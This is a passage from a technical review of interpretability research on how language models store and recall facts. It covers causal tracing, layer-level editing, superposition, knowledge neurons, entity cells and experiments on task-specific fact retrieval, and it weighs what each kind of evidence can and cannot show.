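Hase and colleagues find their own hypothesis surprising, because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones. They cite a 2021 study of BERT by Zhao and colleagues as evidence that swapping layers arbitrarily does great damage. Meng and colleagues had cited 2021 research by Zhao and colleagues as evidence that changing the order of layers makes little difference. Both findings could be right if swapping layers does damage only when the layers are far apart.

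To find out where a fact is stored, an experimenter has to identify the weights that supply it when the model runs without interference. Neither tracing nor editing does this directly. Tracing comes closer because it examines how the unedited model reaches its answer. Hase and colleagues credit it with revealing the role of the subject's last token, which is also where ROME works best.

### Evidence that middle layers take part in recall

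If the middle feed-forward layers supply facts, they should matter when a model recalls a fact but not when it guesses or writes ordinary prose. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* using PRISM, a method that sorts a model's predictions into four kinds.

In generic language modelling, the model continues a sentence from Wikipedia with something that isn't a fact. In guesswork, it gives an answer of the right type, such as a city, but changes it when the question is reworded. In heuristic recall, it relies on a surface clue; for example, it answers "Korea" because a person's name sounds Korean. Saynova and colleagues collected these cases using invented people, about whom the model couldn't have memorised anything. In exact fact recall, the model gives the right answer consistently, no known surface clue explains it, and the subject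 is famous enough that the model has probably memorised the fact.

They ran causal tracing on 1,000 examples of each kind in GPT-2 XL. For exact recall, the effect of restoring feed-forward outputs at the subject's last token peaked clearly in the middle layers, as Meng and colleagues had found. Generic language modelling showed no such peak. No position was decisive for heuristic recall, and in guesswork the late layers at the prompt's last token mattered most. The results were broadly similar in two Llama 2 models.

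A second method gave a consistent result. When Saynova and colleagues blocked attention from the prompt's last position to the subject, the probability of the answer fell by as much as 80 per cent in exact recall, but by only 7 per cent in generic language modelling.

This is the best support for the middle-layer account, because the pattern appears when the model recalls a fact and disappears when there is nothing to recall, as a theory of recall would predict. Saynova and colleagues point out that this doesn't conflict with the results of Hase and colleagues, since a poor guide to editing may still be a good guide to recall. But the exact-recall examples for GPT-2 XL come from only 191 different facts, and all the prompts put the subject first. The pattern might also come from the middle layers recognising a famous name, which is necessary for exact recall but impossible for an invented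 person.

PRISM also gives a reason to distrust averages. Saynova and colleagues traced a mixture of exact recall, heuristics and guesswork in about equal parts. The average showed the middle-layer peak, even though two-thirds of the examples don't show it when traced separately. In CounterFact, they judged that GPT-2 XL probably relies on surface clues for 510 of the 1,209 facts it gets right, and that another 365 concern subjects too obscure for it to have memorised. An average over such a dataset doesn't show what happens for any one fact in it.

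### Location in newer models

GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and GPT-J from 2021. Researchers have since run similar experiments on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models and found that a fact's location depends on much more than the fact itself.

The layer a fact is traced to can change with the wording of the prompt. In GPT-2 XL, Benz and colleagues traced "The Space Needle is located in downtown" to layer 18 and "You can find the Space Needle in downtown" to layer 14. They traced three wordings of the Eiffel Tower's location to layers 12, 16 and 20. They tried only a handful of examples, and the layers they found were in roughly the same region, so the results are stronger evidence against the claim that a fact is stored in layer 14 than against the claim that it is stored in the middle layers.

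Further training can move the peak too. In *Moir* (2026), the peak for Qwen3 shifts from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. If the peak marked where facts are stored, instruction tuning would have had to move them six layers. It seems more likely that the facts stayed where they were and the model began to use them differently. *Moir* nevertheless treats concentrated traces as a sign of "highly localized factual storage" and uses them to choose which layers to change in its new editing method.

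Even the kind of layer involved in recall varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) finds that recall in Qwen-based models is concentrated in attention layers, not feed-forward layers. Yet when Suresh and Hariharan made 2,000 edits to feed-forward weights in Qwen2.5-3B using AlphaEdit, a method descended from ROME, the new answer ranked above the old one 99.8 per cent of the time. In Gemma-2-2B, the same method succeeded only 45 per cent of the time. They suspect that a normalisation step after Gemma's feed-forward layers distorts the edit. So the success or failure of an edit doesn't show whether a model normally stores or recalls facts in that kind of layer.

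Some recent work does measure tracing and editing separately. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. It ranks groups of layers by causal tracing and by how well edits work there. The two rankings nearly match in a model called LLaDA, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation is only 0.33 in another model, Dream, because edits still work in layers where tracing effects have faded. Two other ways of locating recall agreed with the traces in both models, so the mismatch isn't specific to causal tracing.

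In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) tried every layer to find the best one to edit. One fixed layer per model and dataset usually did almost as well as choosing the best layer for each fact. On the hardest dataset, a fixed layer in Gemma3-12B scored 0.85, compared with 0.68 for the layer that causal tracing recommended. These results help engineers choose a layer to edit, but they don't show where facts are stored. If one layer is best for editing thousands of different facts, that is probably because of how it influences later layers.

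In some settings the choice of layer hardly matters. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a success rate of 95.2 per cent when editing Gemma3 in layers chosen by tracing, and 94.8 per cent when editing the last three layers.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, tested which layers a model can skip. In their example, the model completes "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". They sent the vectors at Merkel's name straight to a later layer and gave the layers in between vectors from the same prompt about Bill Gates, for whom the answer is "English". If the model still outputs "German", it can answer without processing Merkel's name in those layers. Her vectors could skip to layer 4 and then to layer 8, but skipping directly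 to layer 5 produced "English".

In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them. Most facts also had at least one alternative set of layers that produced the right answer, usually deeper in the network and longer than the set the model normally uses. These results are evidence against the idea that a single layer holds each fact.

The layers found to be necessary may not be the ones that store the fact. A necessary layer might supply "German", or it might only convert the vector into a form that another layer can use, as Hochman and colleagues acknowledge. The skipped layers also still work normally at other positions, such as the end of the prompt, and could contribute there. Hochman and colleagues think Hase and colleagues got their results because an edit works if it changes a necessary step, whether or not the fact comes from that step.

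Other studies still don't distinguish where knowledge is stored from where restoring a state helps. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traces general rules in GPT-J and calls its results "storage patterns", although the experiment measured only the effect of restoring states. That effect peaks in layers 2 to 4 for formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule, and in layers 13 to 15 for particular instances of it.

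Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *SCAN*, ask where a model encodes facts "within its parameters", but answer by examining its activations. They re-describe each feed-forward layer in Gemma2-2B and Qwen3-8B as a large set of features and calculate which ones influence the answer. The influential features are mostly in shallow layers at the subject's last token, and mostly in middle to deep layers at the prompt's last token. Some have little to do with the particular fact. For a question about one mathematician's mother tongue, two of them represented languages in general, and a prompt about a different Dutch speaker also activated them. The researchers then edit the features and report near-perfect success. But their method adds a correction to the model's activations and leaves its weights unchanged, so its success can't confirm where the weights store anything.

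*Circuit-Diff* (2026) uses causal tracing to choose layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B for editing, but sensibly also tests seven other ranges on the same 1,000 facts.

### Questions to ask about a claimed location

Suppose somebody claims that GPT-J stores the Space Needle's city in layer 6. A reader can ask the following:

1. Which part of layer 6 do they mean, and at which token? Attention and feed-forward layers give different traces, and so do the subject's last token and the end of the prompt.
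2. Does the model recall the city or guess it? The answer should survive rewording, and the researchers should have ruled out surface clues such as a city's name inside the subject's.
3. Does the evidence concern the Space Needle or an average? Layer 6 became the default for GPT-J because of averaged traces. Of the 652 facts that Hase and colleagues traced individually, many peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.
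4. How many layers did the experimenters restore at once? The published trace of the Space Needle restores ten at a time, so no single layer can take the credit. Wide windows also shift the peaks. With a window of ten, the result for "layer 5" comes from restoring layers 1 to 10, while "layer 1" covers only layers 1 to 5, which gives layer 5 an advantage.
5. Did the same edit fail at other layers? In GPT-J, ROME worked at nearly every layer that Hase and colleagues tried, so its success at layer 6 says very little about layer 6.
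6. If disabling the layer's weights removes the answer, can the model still say when the Space Needle opened? A model that has lost both answers may just have stopped recognising the name.

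## Checking whether a neuron holds a single record

Even if a layer did hold a fact, the fact could be in one neuron or spread over thousands. A single neuron would be a convenient record because it has one key and one value, and an experimenter can switch it off without changing any other neuron's weights. Several research groups have found neurons that seem specific to one fact or one person.

Networks have too few neurons to give each fact its own. The model that Geva and colleagues studied has only 65,536 neurons for everything it learned from Wikipedia. If each neuron held one fact, the model would soon run out and have none left for grammar. Networks can get around this shortage only by using the same neurons for several things.

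### Fitting more features than dimensions

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text mentions the Louvre". Researchers usually picture each feature as a direction in the space of activations. Like the keys of an associative memory, these directions can't all be at right angles once they outnumber the dimensions, so some must overlap, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains. This overlap is called superposition.

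Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training can produce it. Their network receives a list of feature values *x*, compresses it into a shorter list *h*, and tries to recover the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Training adjusts *W* and *b* to bring *x*′ as close as possible to *x*, giving more weight to the features the experimenters marked as important.

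The smallest case represents two features with one number, using weights of 1 and −1. The first feature stands for the Space Needle, the second stands for the Louvre, and *b* is zero. Then *h* is the first value minus the second, and the network recovers the two features as ReLU(*h*) and ReLU(−*h*).

| Input (Space Needle, Louvre) | *h* | Recovered values |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) |
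| (0, 0.5) | −0.5 | (0, 0.5) |
| (0.8, 0.5) | 0.3 | (0.3, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) |

The network recovers either landmark perfectly when it appears alone. Without ReLU, the first row would return −0.8 for the Louvre, which is the same crosstalk that Kohonen described. ReLU sets this value to zero because it is negative. When both landmarks appear, the network loses most or all of the information, but this hardly matters if the landmarks are rare. If each appears in one text in a hundred, independently of the other, both appear together in one text in ten thousand.

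Rarity also mattered when Elhage and colleagues trained networks to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were nearly always active, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and left out the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network represented four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it represented all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

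Superposition doesn't rule out a neuron that represents a single feature, because an important feature can still have a dimension to itself. Elhage and colleagues also say it is very unclear which of their findings carry over to real networks. But facts seem well suited to sharing dimensions, since most sentences involve only a few of them.

Experiments on single neurons are hard to interpret when facts share neurons. Suppose a layer has four neurons, and each fact activates a different pair, giving each neuron in the pair a response of 1. Four neurons form six pairs, so the layer can hold six facts. To recognise the fact on neurons 1 and 2, a later neuron adds their responses, subtracts 1, and sets any negative result to zero. The result is 1 when only that fact is active and 0 when only one of the other facts is active.

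Silencing neuron 1 erases this fact and the two others that use neuron 1. The remaining three facts are unaffected, so an experimenter who happened to use one of them as a control would conclude that neuron 1 holds a single fact.

### Memorising examples in superposition

Arbitrary facts, like general concepts, may be stored in superposition rather than in neurons of their own. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) considered how a language model could memorise texts word for word. It could use a lookup table in which a separate neuron detects each text and triggers its continuation, but they call this "extremely inefficient". They point out that memorised texts are ideal for superposition because no two of them occur at once.

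They tested the idea by training the same kind of network on small sets of examples. Each example had 10,000 features, almost all of them zero, and the network had to compress it into two numbers. When there were few examples, the network largely ignored the features and memorised the examples themselves. It spaced them evenly around a circle, so 20 examples would form a regular 20-sided polygon.

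With exact arithmetic, this network could memorise any number of examples, provided they had equal length and were at right angles to one another. Both of its hidden units help to encode almost every example, so setting one to zero would disturb nearly all of them. An engineer could not remove just one example by deleting a unit.

With about 5,000 examples, the network switched to representing five of the general features, again as a pentagon. In between, its errors on new data rose before they fell. Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher whose replication appears with the paper, found that the switch came when each feature had occurred roughly ten times. When he repeated one example five times in a set of 30,000, the network gave that example its own direction, in place of one of the five general features.

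Jermyn's result suggests that repetition could make a language model handle a famous quotation differently from less repeated text. But Henighan and colleagues call their study very preliminary and chose settings to produce the most extreme version of the effect. They show that a network can memorise individual examples without separate records, but not how often language models do so.

### Whether overlapping facts can be separate beliefs

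The philosophers Ramsey, Stich and Garon had already asked, in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990), whether a network that stores many facts in the same weights could have beliefs in the ordinary sense.

People usually talk about beliefs as functionally discrete states that have a meaning and help to cause what people think and do. Ramsey and colleagues call this view propositional modularity. For example, Henry can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. Inspector Clouseau may know that the village hotel is closed and that the morning train no longer runs. Either fact would show him that the butler is lying, and we assume that he drew the conclusion from one, the other or both.

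Ramsey and colleagues trained a network with 16 inputs, four hidden units and one output to judge whether 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur", were true. It also accepted "Cats have legs", which was not in its training set. They trained a second network on the same statements plus one more. The two networks differed in many places, but no part of the second one corresponded to the added statement. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether one stored proposition helped to cause a particular answer.

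They argue that if human memory works like these networks, then there are no beliefs of the kind we ordinarily talk about. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* calls this the "most widely-debated" argument that uses such networks to conclude that beliefs don't exist. Some philosophers reply that when people talk about beliefs in everyday life, they aren't claiming anything about how a brain or network is built.

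The argument also moves too quickly from shared weights to inseparable facts. An associative memory can spread two pairs over every weight and still keep them apart. Let the Space Needle have the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value (1, 1), and let the Louvre have the key (0.8, −0.6) and the value (1, −1). The memory is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.6 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.4 & 0.2 \\ -0.2 & 1.4 \end{pmatrix}$$

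Both pairs contribute to all four weights, but their keys are at right angles, so each key returns exactly its own value. If the engineer subtracts the Louvre's table, the Louvre's key returns nothing and the Space Needle's reading stays the same, so the memory loses one fact and nothing else, as with Henry.

Ramsey and colleagues list among the objections to their argument that facts might be separate in some hidden way. Comparing two trained networks can't rule this out, because some of the differences may come from the training rather than the extra statement. To find out whether facts are functionally discrete, a researcher has to try to change one and see what else changes.

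### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, tested individual neurons in BERT, which has 12 layers with 3,072 neurons each. They gave the model sentences with a missing word, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and scored how much each neuron contributed to the right answer.

To compute the score, they raise one neuron's response from zero to its normal value *w̄* in small steps, and add up the resulting changes in the answer's probability *P*:

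$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar{w}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\,d\alpha = P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$$

The second equality follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. If the model gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.9 normally and 0.7 with the neuron switched off, the neuron's score is 0.2.

A neuron could score highly because it handles grammar or word choice. Dai and colleagues therefore reworded each fact in several ways and kept only the neurons that scored highly for most of the wordings. This left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. Two facts with the same relation shared 1.23 of these neurons on average, while two with different relations shared almost none.

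Switching these neurons off lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activity raised it by 31 per cent. Making the same changes to neurons that Dai and colleagues chose only for being highly active had almost no effect.

These results are less surprising than they look, because the method selects neurons whose removal lowers the probability. The small number of neurons is also partly a choice, since Dai and colleagues adjusted the cut-off for each relation until the average was between two and five neurons per fact. Even if a fact were spread over 500 neurons, the method would still select only a few.

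A separate test with text from the web is better evidence. The neurons' average response was 0.485 to texts containing both the subject and the answer, with the answer hidden, and 0.019 to texts chosen for containing only the subject. For Ireland's capital, the texts that produced the strongest responses described Dublin as the capital, while those that produced the weakest mentioned Dublin and Ireland without describing Dublin as the capital. This suggests that the neurons respond to the relation as well as the names.

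Dai and colleagues also tried to edit facts by changing the neurons' values. They subtracted the old answer's embedding and added eight times the new one's. The new answer became the model's top choice for 34.4 per cent of the facts, compared with none when they edited random neurons. This shows that the neurons influence the answer, but if they held the only record, it is hard to see why such a large edit would fail for about two-thirds of the facts.

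### Neurons that influence answers without holding them

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, used the same method to look for neurons associated with grammar. They gave BERT sentences that required a choice between words such as "this" and "these". The method found one neuron for singular words and another for plural ones, just as it had found neurons for facts. It identified the plural neuron for every tested combination of a noun with "these" or "those".

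A rule like this applies to thousands of nouns, so the neuron can't be a record of one fact. It wasn't specific to plurals either. Switching it off also made "scattered" less probable, a word that appears more often with plurals but also goes with singular nouns, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons hold patterns of word use, not knowledge, and that the theory of knowledge neurons is "at best, an oversimplification".

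The method also finds influential neurons for grammar, so a small set of high-scoring neurons is poor evidence that a fact has a record. This doesn't show that facts lack records, because the method would find influential neurons either way. Changing the grammar neurons reversed BERT's choice between the right and wrong word in at most 5.2 per cent of cases, so other parts of the network could nearly always determine the choice.

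Influential neurons may also do the same job for almost every fact. *Darkness Visible* examines the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small and describes 27 of its 3,072 neurons as a routing circuit. Some respond to features of ordinary prose, while others push the output towards common words such as "the" or suppress unsuitable candidates.

For each of 20 factual prompts, the study ranked the layer's neurons by Dai and colleagues' method. On average, 7.3 of the top 20 belonged to the routing circuit, compared with 0.18 expected by chance. Eight of the circuit's neurons appeared in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts. If these neurons stored individual facts, separate prompts about Paris and Jupiter should have produced different lists.

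Switching off the top 20 neurons then raised the right answer's probability by 8 percentage points on average, with increases for 17 of the 20 prompts. According to *Darkness Visible*, the neurons had been pushing the prediction towards common words and outweighing information that attention had already supplied.

This result is odd because switching off a single neuron with a positive score should lower the probability. The 20 neurons may affect one another strongly, or the ranking may include neurons with large negative scores. In either case, the ranking didn't identify neurons that the model needed for the fact.

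Another test supports the view that this layer adjusts answers more than it supplies them. The study added up the outputs of the neurons outside the routing circuit for each of 160 factual prompts. The right word ranked in the top ten for only 18 of them. The word "second" ranked first after "300,000 km per", but "Paris" ranked 6,092nd for a prompt about France.

These results all come from one small model, and the test of knowledge neurons used only 20 prompts. The last layer is also an unlikely place to find facts if the middle layers supply them, as causal tracing suggests. *Darkness Visible* leaves open what happens in BERT, which reads the words on both sides of a blank.

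### Cells for people and places

The best evidence for narrowly specialized neurons links them to whole subjects rather than single facts. Neuroscientists have long debated whether a brain could have a "grandmother cell", a neuron that responds only to one person. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for similar neurons in seven language models and called them entity cells.

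They chose 200 well-known people, places and other subjects, and wrote prompts about different aspects of each, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump". For each subject, they picked the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently at the last token of the name. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99 per cent of these neurons were in the first six of 28 layers.

Yona and colleagues tested whether the model needed a cell by multiplying the cell's response by numbers as low as −3. When they multiplied the response of Barack Obama's cell by −3, the model's score for recalling facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while its score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed a test of this kind.

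Multiplying a cell's response by −3 changes its contribution more than removing the cell does. Setting the response to zero subtracts the normal contribution once, while multiplying by −3 subtracts it four times. The model might work without the cell but fail when the cell's contribution is reversed and tripled.

Yona and colleagues also tried to make the model recall facts about a subject that the prompt didn't name. They replaced the name with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?", set the activations at X to an average over many subjects, and then activated one subject's cell. They used 109 questions that the model could answer when given the real name, and counted an answer as right if its first token was among the model's five most probable.

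The model got 63.3 per cent right with the correct cell active, and 1.8 per cent with another subject's cell or with only the average. One cell was nearly always as good as several. The 63.3 per cent may be somewhat too high, because Yona and colleagues tried nine strengths for each subject, up to 200 times the normal difference from the average, and kept the best. But such a large difference is hard to explain unless the cells carry information about their subjects.

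The cells also responded to more than one spelling. Most misspellings of Obama's name led to his cell, and "Paris" written in several scripts led to the Paris cell. But in the published list, Madrid shares a cell with the football club Atlético de Madrid, Japan with the Empire of Japan, and Troy with Helen of Troy. Each pair ends in the same word, and Yona and colleagues measured responses at the end of the name, so some cells may partly respond to that word.

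Other model families gave weaker results:

| Model | Cells that passed suppression, out of 200 | Of those, cells that passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

In OLMo, suppressing Obama's cell also reduced recall about Trump. Yona and colleagues suggest that differences in training data may explain part of the gap between model families. The people they tested were also famous, and in the toy models, frequent and important features are the most likely to get their own dimension.

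Even in Qwen, an entity cell isn't a record of one fact. Obama's cell helps the model name his wife and answer other questions about him, but it always adds the same value vector, varying only in strength. That vector could contain the answers themselves, added together like the subject embeddings that Ravfogel and colleagues found in small networks, in which case the cell stores facts. It could also simply identify Obama, so that the cell gives access to facts that later layers supply.

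Both possibilities predict that suppressing the cell harms recall and activating it helps, so suppression and injection can't distinguish them. Yona and colleagues favour the access explanation, writing that the cells "gate access to distributed factual circuits". Their reading fits the causal tracing results better, since a subject's vector from a low layer helped only if the middle feed-forward layers could process it. If the low layers had already supplied the answers, that processing should have mattered less.

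A direct test would activate Obama's cell while blocking the middle feed-forward layers at X. If the model could still name his wife, the case for storage in the cell would be much stronger. In either case, an engineer could not delete just one fact by silencing the cell, since that would affect everything the model knows about Obama.

### Why a missing effect doesn't prove absence

Some neurons may hold useful information even though switching them off has no effect. One reason is that another neuron supplies the same answer. Researchers use the term "degenerate knowledge neurons" for sets of neurons that can each produce the same fact. "Degenerate" comes from biology, where degeneracy means that different structures can do the same job.

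Suppose two neurons each add 5 to the score for "Seattle", and the only other candidate has a score of 2. Softmax gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.9997. Removing one neuron leaves scores of 5 and 2, and the probability is still 0.95. Removing both lowers it to 0.12. An experimenter who removes them one at a time would conclude that neither is important.

A network can also compensate for damage during the same run, which researchers call self-repair. Suppose neuron A adds 5 to "Seattle" whenever the prompt mentions the Space Needle. A later neuron B also detects the Space Needle, but its input weights subtract whatever support for "Seattle" is already in the residual stream. Its response is

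$$\mathrm{ReLU}(5n - s)$$

where *n* is 1 if the prompt mentions the Space Needle and 0 otherwise, and *s* is the existing support for "Seattle". Normally *s* is 5, so B does nothing. If the experimenter silences A, *s* falls to 0, and B responds with 5 and restores the answer.

If a model needs either neuron A or neuron B to answer, silencing only one of them changes nothing. Dai and colleagues' attribution score would miss both neurons too, because it equals the effect of switching off one neuron. Self-repair can also happen without a dedicated backup. Many transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer processes it, so removing one contribution makes the others relatively larger.

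Testing neurons in groups would reveal this kind of backup, but there are too many groups to try. BERT's 36,864 neurons form nearly 680 million pairs, and a fact with three backups would survive the removal of any pair. Experimenters therefore need a way to guess which neurons belong together. Work on whole layers suggests that backups are common, since Hochman and colleagues found at least one alternative set of layers for most of the facts they tested.

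An average can also hide an effect. In *Darkness Visible*, five neurons supplied 54 per cent of the size of the last layer's output on the tokens where they were most active. Switching them off raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by only 0.2 per cent. That average combines a 2.4 per cent rise on text that was hard for the model to predict with a 0.4 per cent fall on easy text.

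If a network still gives the same answer after a neuron is removed, this shows only that the fact was not stored solely in that neuron. The neuron may hold some information about the fact, and anyone who wants to delete the fact would have to deal with that neuron too.

### Comparing neurons with learned features

If neurons are the wrong units, the features of a sparse autoencoder might be better ones. An autoencoder can search for directions that several neurons share, and under superposition most features would be directions of this kind. But *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* compared neurons with autoencoder features in several models and found only a small advantage for the autoencoder features.

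In one test, a language model described what made each feature or neuron active, then used its description to predict when that feature or neuron would be active on new text. In the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, autoencoder features scored 0.78 and ordinary neurons scored 0.71. When the researchers kept only the ten most active neurons for each token, the neurons scored 0.77. Neurons in a network with random weights scored 0.68, even though that network had learned nothing.

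One of the researchers also inspected 50 neurons and 50 autoencoder features without knowing which were which. The researcher found a broad concept in eight neurons and nine autoencoder features, and no clear pattern in 36 neurons and 35 autoencoder features. Most of both kinds were hard to interpret, though one person's judgement of so few examples can't establish small differences between them.

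The study then examined a transcoder, a second network that imitates a feed-forward layer using features that are rarely active. About two-thirds of its features had no close counterpart among the layer's own value vectors. The researchers couldn't tell whether the transcoder had separated concepts that share neurons, as superposition would require, or had learned features that the layer doesn't use.

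A further test comes closest to checking whether a feature works as a record. It edits features to try to change one fact about a subject, such as Japan's continent, without changing others, such as its capital. In Gemma-2-2B, editing neurons changed the intended fact only 1.2 per cent of the time, and editing autoencoder features changed it only 0.2 per cent of the time. The other facts stayed the same 95 per cent of the time with neurons and 98.5 per cent with autoencoder features, as expected from edits that change almost nothing.

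## Checking whether a model answers and updates like a database

A model could behave like a knowledge base even if it doesn't store facts as tidy records. It would have to give the same answer about the Space Needle however someone asked, and a single correction would have to change all of those answers. Petroni and colleagues' 2019 fill-in-the-blank test measured neither property, because a good score shows only that a model can complete those particular sentences.

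Researchers soon found ways to get inconsistent answers from a model. In 2021 Elazar and colleagues showed that paraphrasing a question could change a model's answer. Berglund and colleagues then described the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" fails to infer "B is A". For example, a model may correctly name the Boardwalk club as the venue of Oasis's first gig but fail to name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig there. An associative memory has a similar weakness, as the two-landmark example showed.

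These results show that a model's answers depend on the wording and direction of a question, but not whether the weights hold one entry that the model fails to retrieve for some questions, or something more scattered.

### Learning one fact for six kinds of question

In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) tested a model on the same fact through different tasks. For the capital of France, the model had to continue the sentence "The capital city of France is", fill in a blank, answer an open question, pick the right city from four, pick the wrong city from two, or judge whether a statement was true. They used 230 facts from five relations, such as countries' capitals and musicians' instruments, with ten wordings for each task.

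If all six tasks draw on the same entry, a model that learns the fact for one task should have it for the others too. The model also has to learn the tasks themselves, since it can't show what it knows through multiple choice before it can handle multiple choice. Elhelo and colleagues therefore state the prediction as

$$E(f,t) \le \max\big(E(f,\bar t),\; E(\cdot,t)\big)$$

Here *E*(*f*, *t*) is the first point in training when the model reliably retrieves fact *f* on task *t*. The next term is the first point when it retrieves *f* on any other task, and the last is the point when it can retrieve at least a quarter of all facts on task *t*.

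They tested the prediction on OLMo-3-7B, whose developers have published copies saved throughout its training. In each of 105 copies, they counted a fact as retrieved if the right answer's probability, averaged over wordings and adjusted for chance, was above 0.6. The 230 facts and six tasks make 1,380 pairs. They left out 349 that couldn't test the prediction, for instance because the model first learned the fact on the target task itself. Of the other 1,031 pairs, 47.9 per cent violated the prediction. For the 32-billion-parameter version, the violation rate was 50.3 per cent. Moving the threshold to 0.4 or 0.8 left the smaller model's rate near half, but at 0.8 the larger model's rate fell to 33.5 per cent.

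Two features of the test could inflate these figures. First, a plain sentence has many good continuations. "The capital city of France is" could go on "one of the most visited in Europe", so a low probability for "Paris" doesn't mean the model lacks the fact. Sentence completion had the worst results, but the violation rate would still be about 45 per cent without it.

The other explanation is that tasks differ in difficulty. Picking Paris from a list takes less knowledge than producing it, so a single entry that grew stronger during training might support multiple choice long before it supported an open question. The results partly fit this explanation. Facts the model had learned on a multiple-choice task carried over on time to tasks other than true-or-false judgements in only 3 to 42 per cent of cases. But facts the model could already supply in a blank also failed to carry over in 24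 to 60 per cent of cases, depending on the target task, which is harder to explain with a single strengthening entry.

Elhelo and colleagues also found that a fact's general difficulty and a task's general difficulty could not together account for the model's probabilities. In the final model, particular combinations of fact and task explained 23 per cent of the variation. Differences between wordings of the same question explained 39 per cent, slightly more than differences between facts did, so the paraphrase problem from 2021 remained.

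### Switching off a fact for one kind of question

The same researchers then looked inside four other models, from the OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 families. For each fact and task they trained a mask, a set of on-off switches covering every feed-forward neuron and attention head. The training looked for a small group of components that met three conditions:

- Switching the group off removes the model's answer.
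- Copying the group's activations from a normal run restores the answer when placeholder letters have replaced the subject's name.
- Neither intervention affects the same fact on other tasks, or other facts on the same task.

They found such groups in every model. In a representative test on the official languages of countries, using OLMo-2-7B, switching off a group cut accuracy on its own task by 29 to 89 per cent, depending on the task. Accuracy on the same fact in other tasks, and on other facts in the same task, changed by at most 8 per cent. Copying the activations recovered 69 to 102 per cent of the accuracy that the placeholders had removed. All these figures come from wordings that the mask training hadn't used. In the largest model, Gemma-2-27B, switching off a group cut accuracy on its own task by 10 to 93 per cent, with side effects of at most 2 per cent.

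An ordinary database has no components like these. Damaging a row should harm one fact on all tasks, and damaging the program that handles one type of query should harm all facts on that task. The masks had neither effect, which is strong evidence against the idea that the model stores each fact in one entry and retrieves it with a general-purpose reader.

This is weaker evidence that the model keeps a separate copy of the fact for each task. The training penalised any mask that impaired the model's use of the fact on other tasks, so the search would have avoided a shared entry even if the network had one. The copied activations could also contain information that a shared entry had supplied earlier in the network. Elhelo and colleagues reply that a component serving one fact on one task already encodes which fact it serves, so calling it storage or readout makes no difference. That doesn't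 seem to follow, because a neuron could respond to France in multiple-choice questions without containing "Paris", just as Obama's entity cell may identify him without containing his wife's name.

The search required the groups of neurons for a fact's different tasks to be separate, but this rule made little difference. When the researchers removed it, two groups for the same fact shared only about 5 per cent of their neurons, compared with 0.4 per cent for random groups from the same layers.

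The paper acknowledges that other components may also contribute to an answer, and that it doesn't count how many groups could support the same fact. Its facts are all triples, and the mask experiments used only facts that the model could already answer on every task. Obscure facts may behave differently.

The masks also helped to explain why models often do better when they write out their reasoning before answering (chain-of-thought). When Gemma-2-9B had to identify a landmark's country, switching off a task's own components cut accuracy by 20 to 72 per cent if the model answered directly, but by only 12 to 30 per cent if it reasoned first. Switching off the most harmful choice of another task's components cut direct accuracy by at most 8 per cent, but accuracy with reasoning by 11 to 31 per cent. Reasoning therefore seems to draw on components for several tasks. This makes sense if a model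 facing a multiple-choice question first writes "this landmark is in Egypt", which is close to completing a sentence, and then reads the answer from its own text.

### Facts a model can complete but not recall

When a model gives a wrong answer, the fact may be missing from its weights, or it may be there but inaccessible through that question. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these cases using only the models' behaviour. They asked 13 models ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with eight responses per question.

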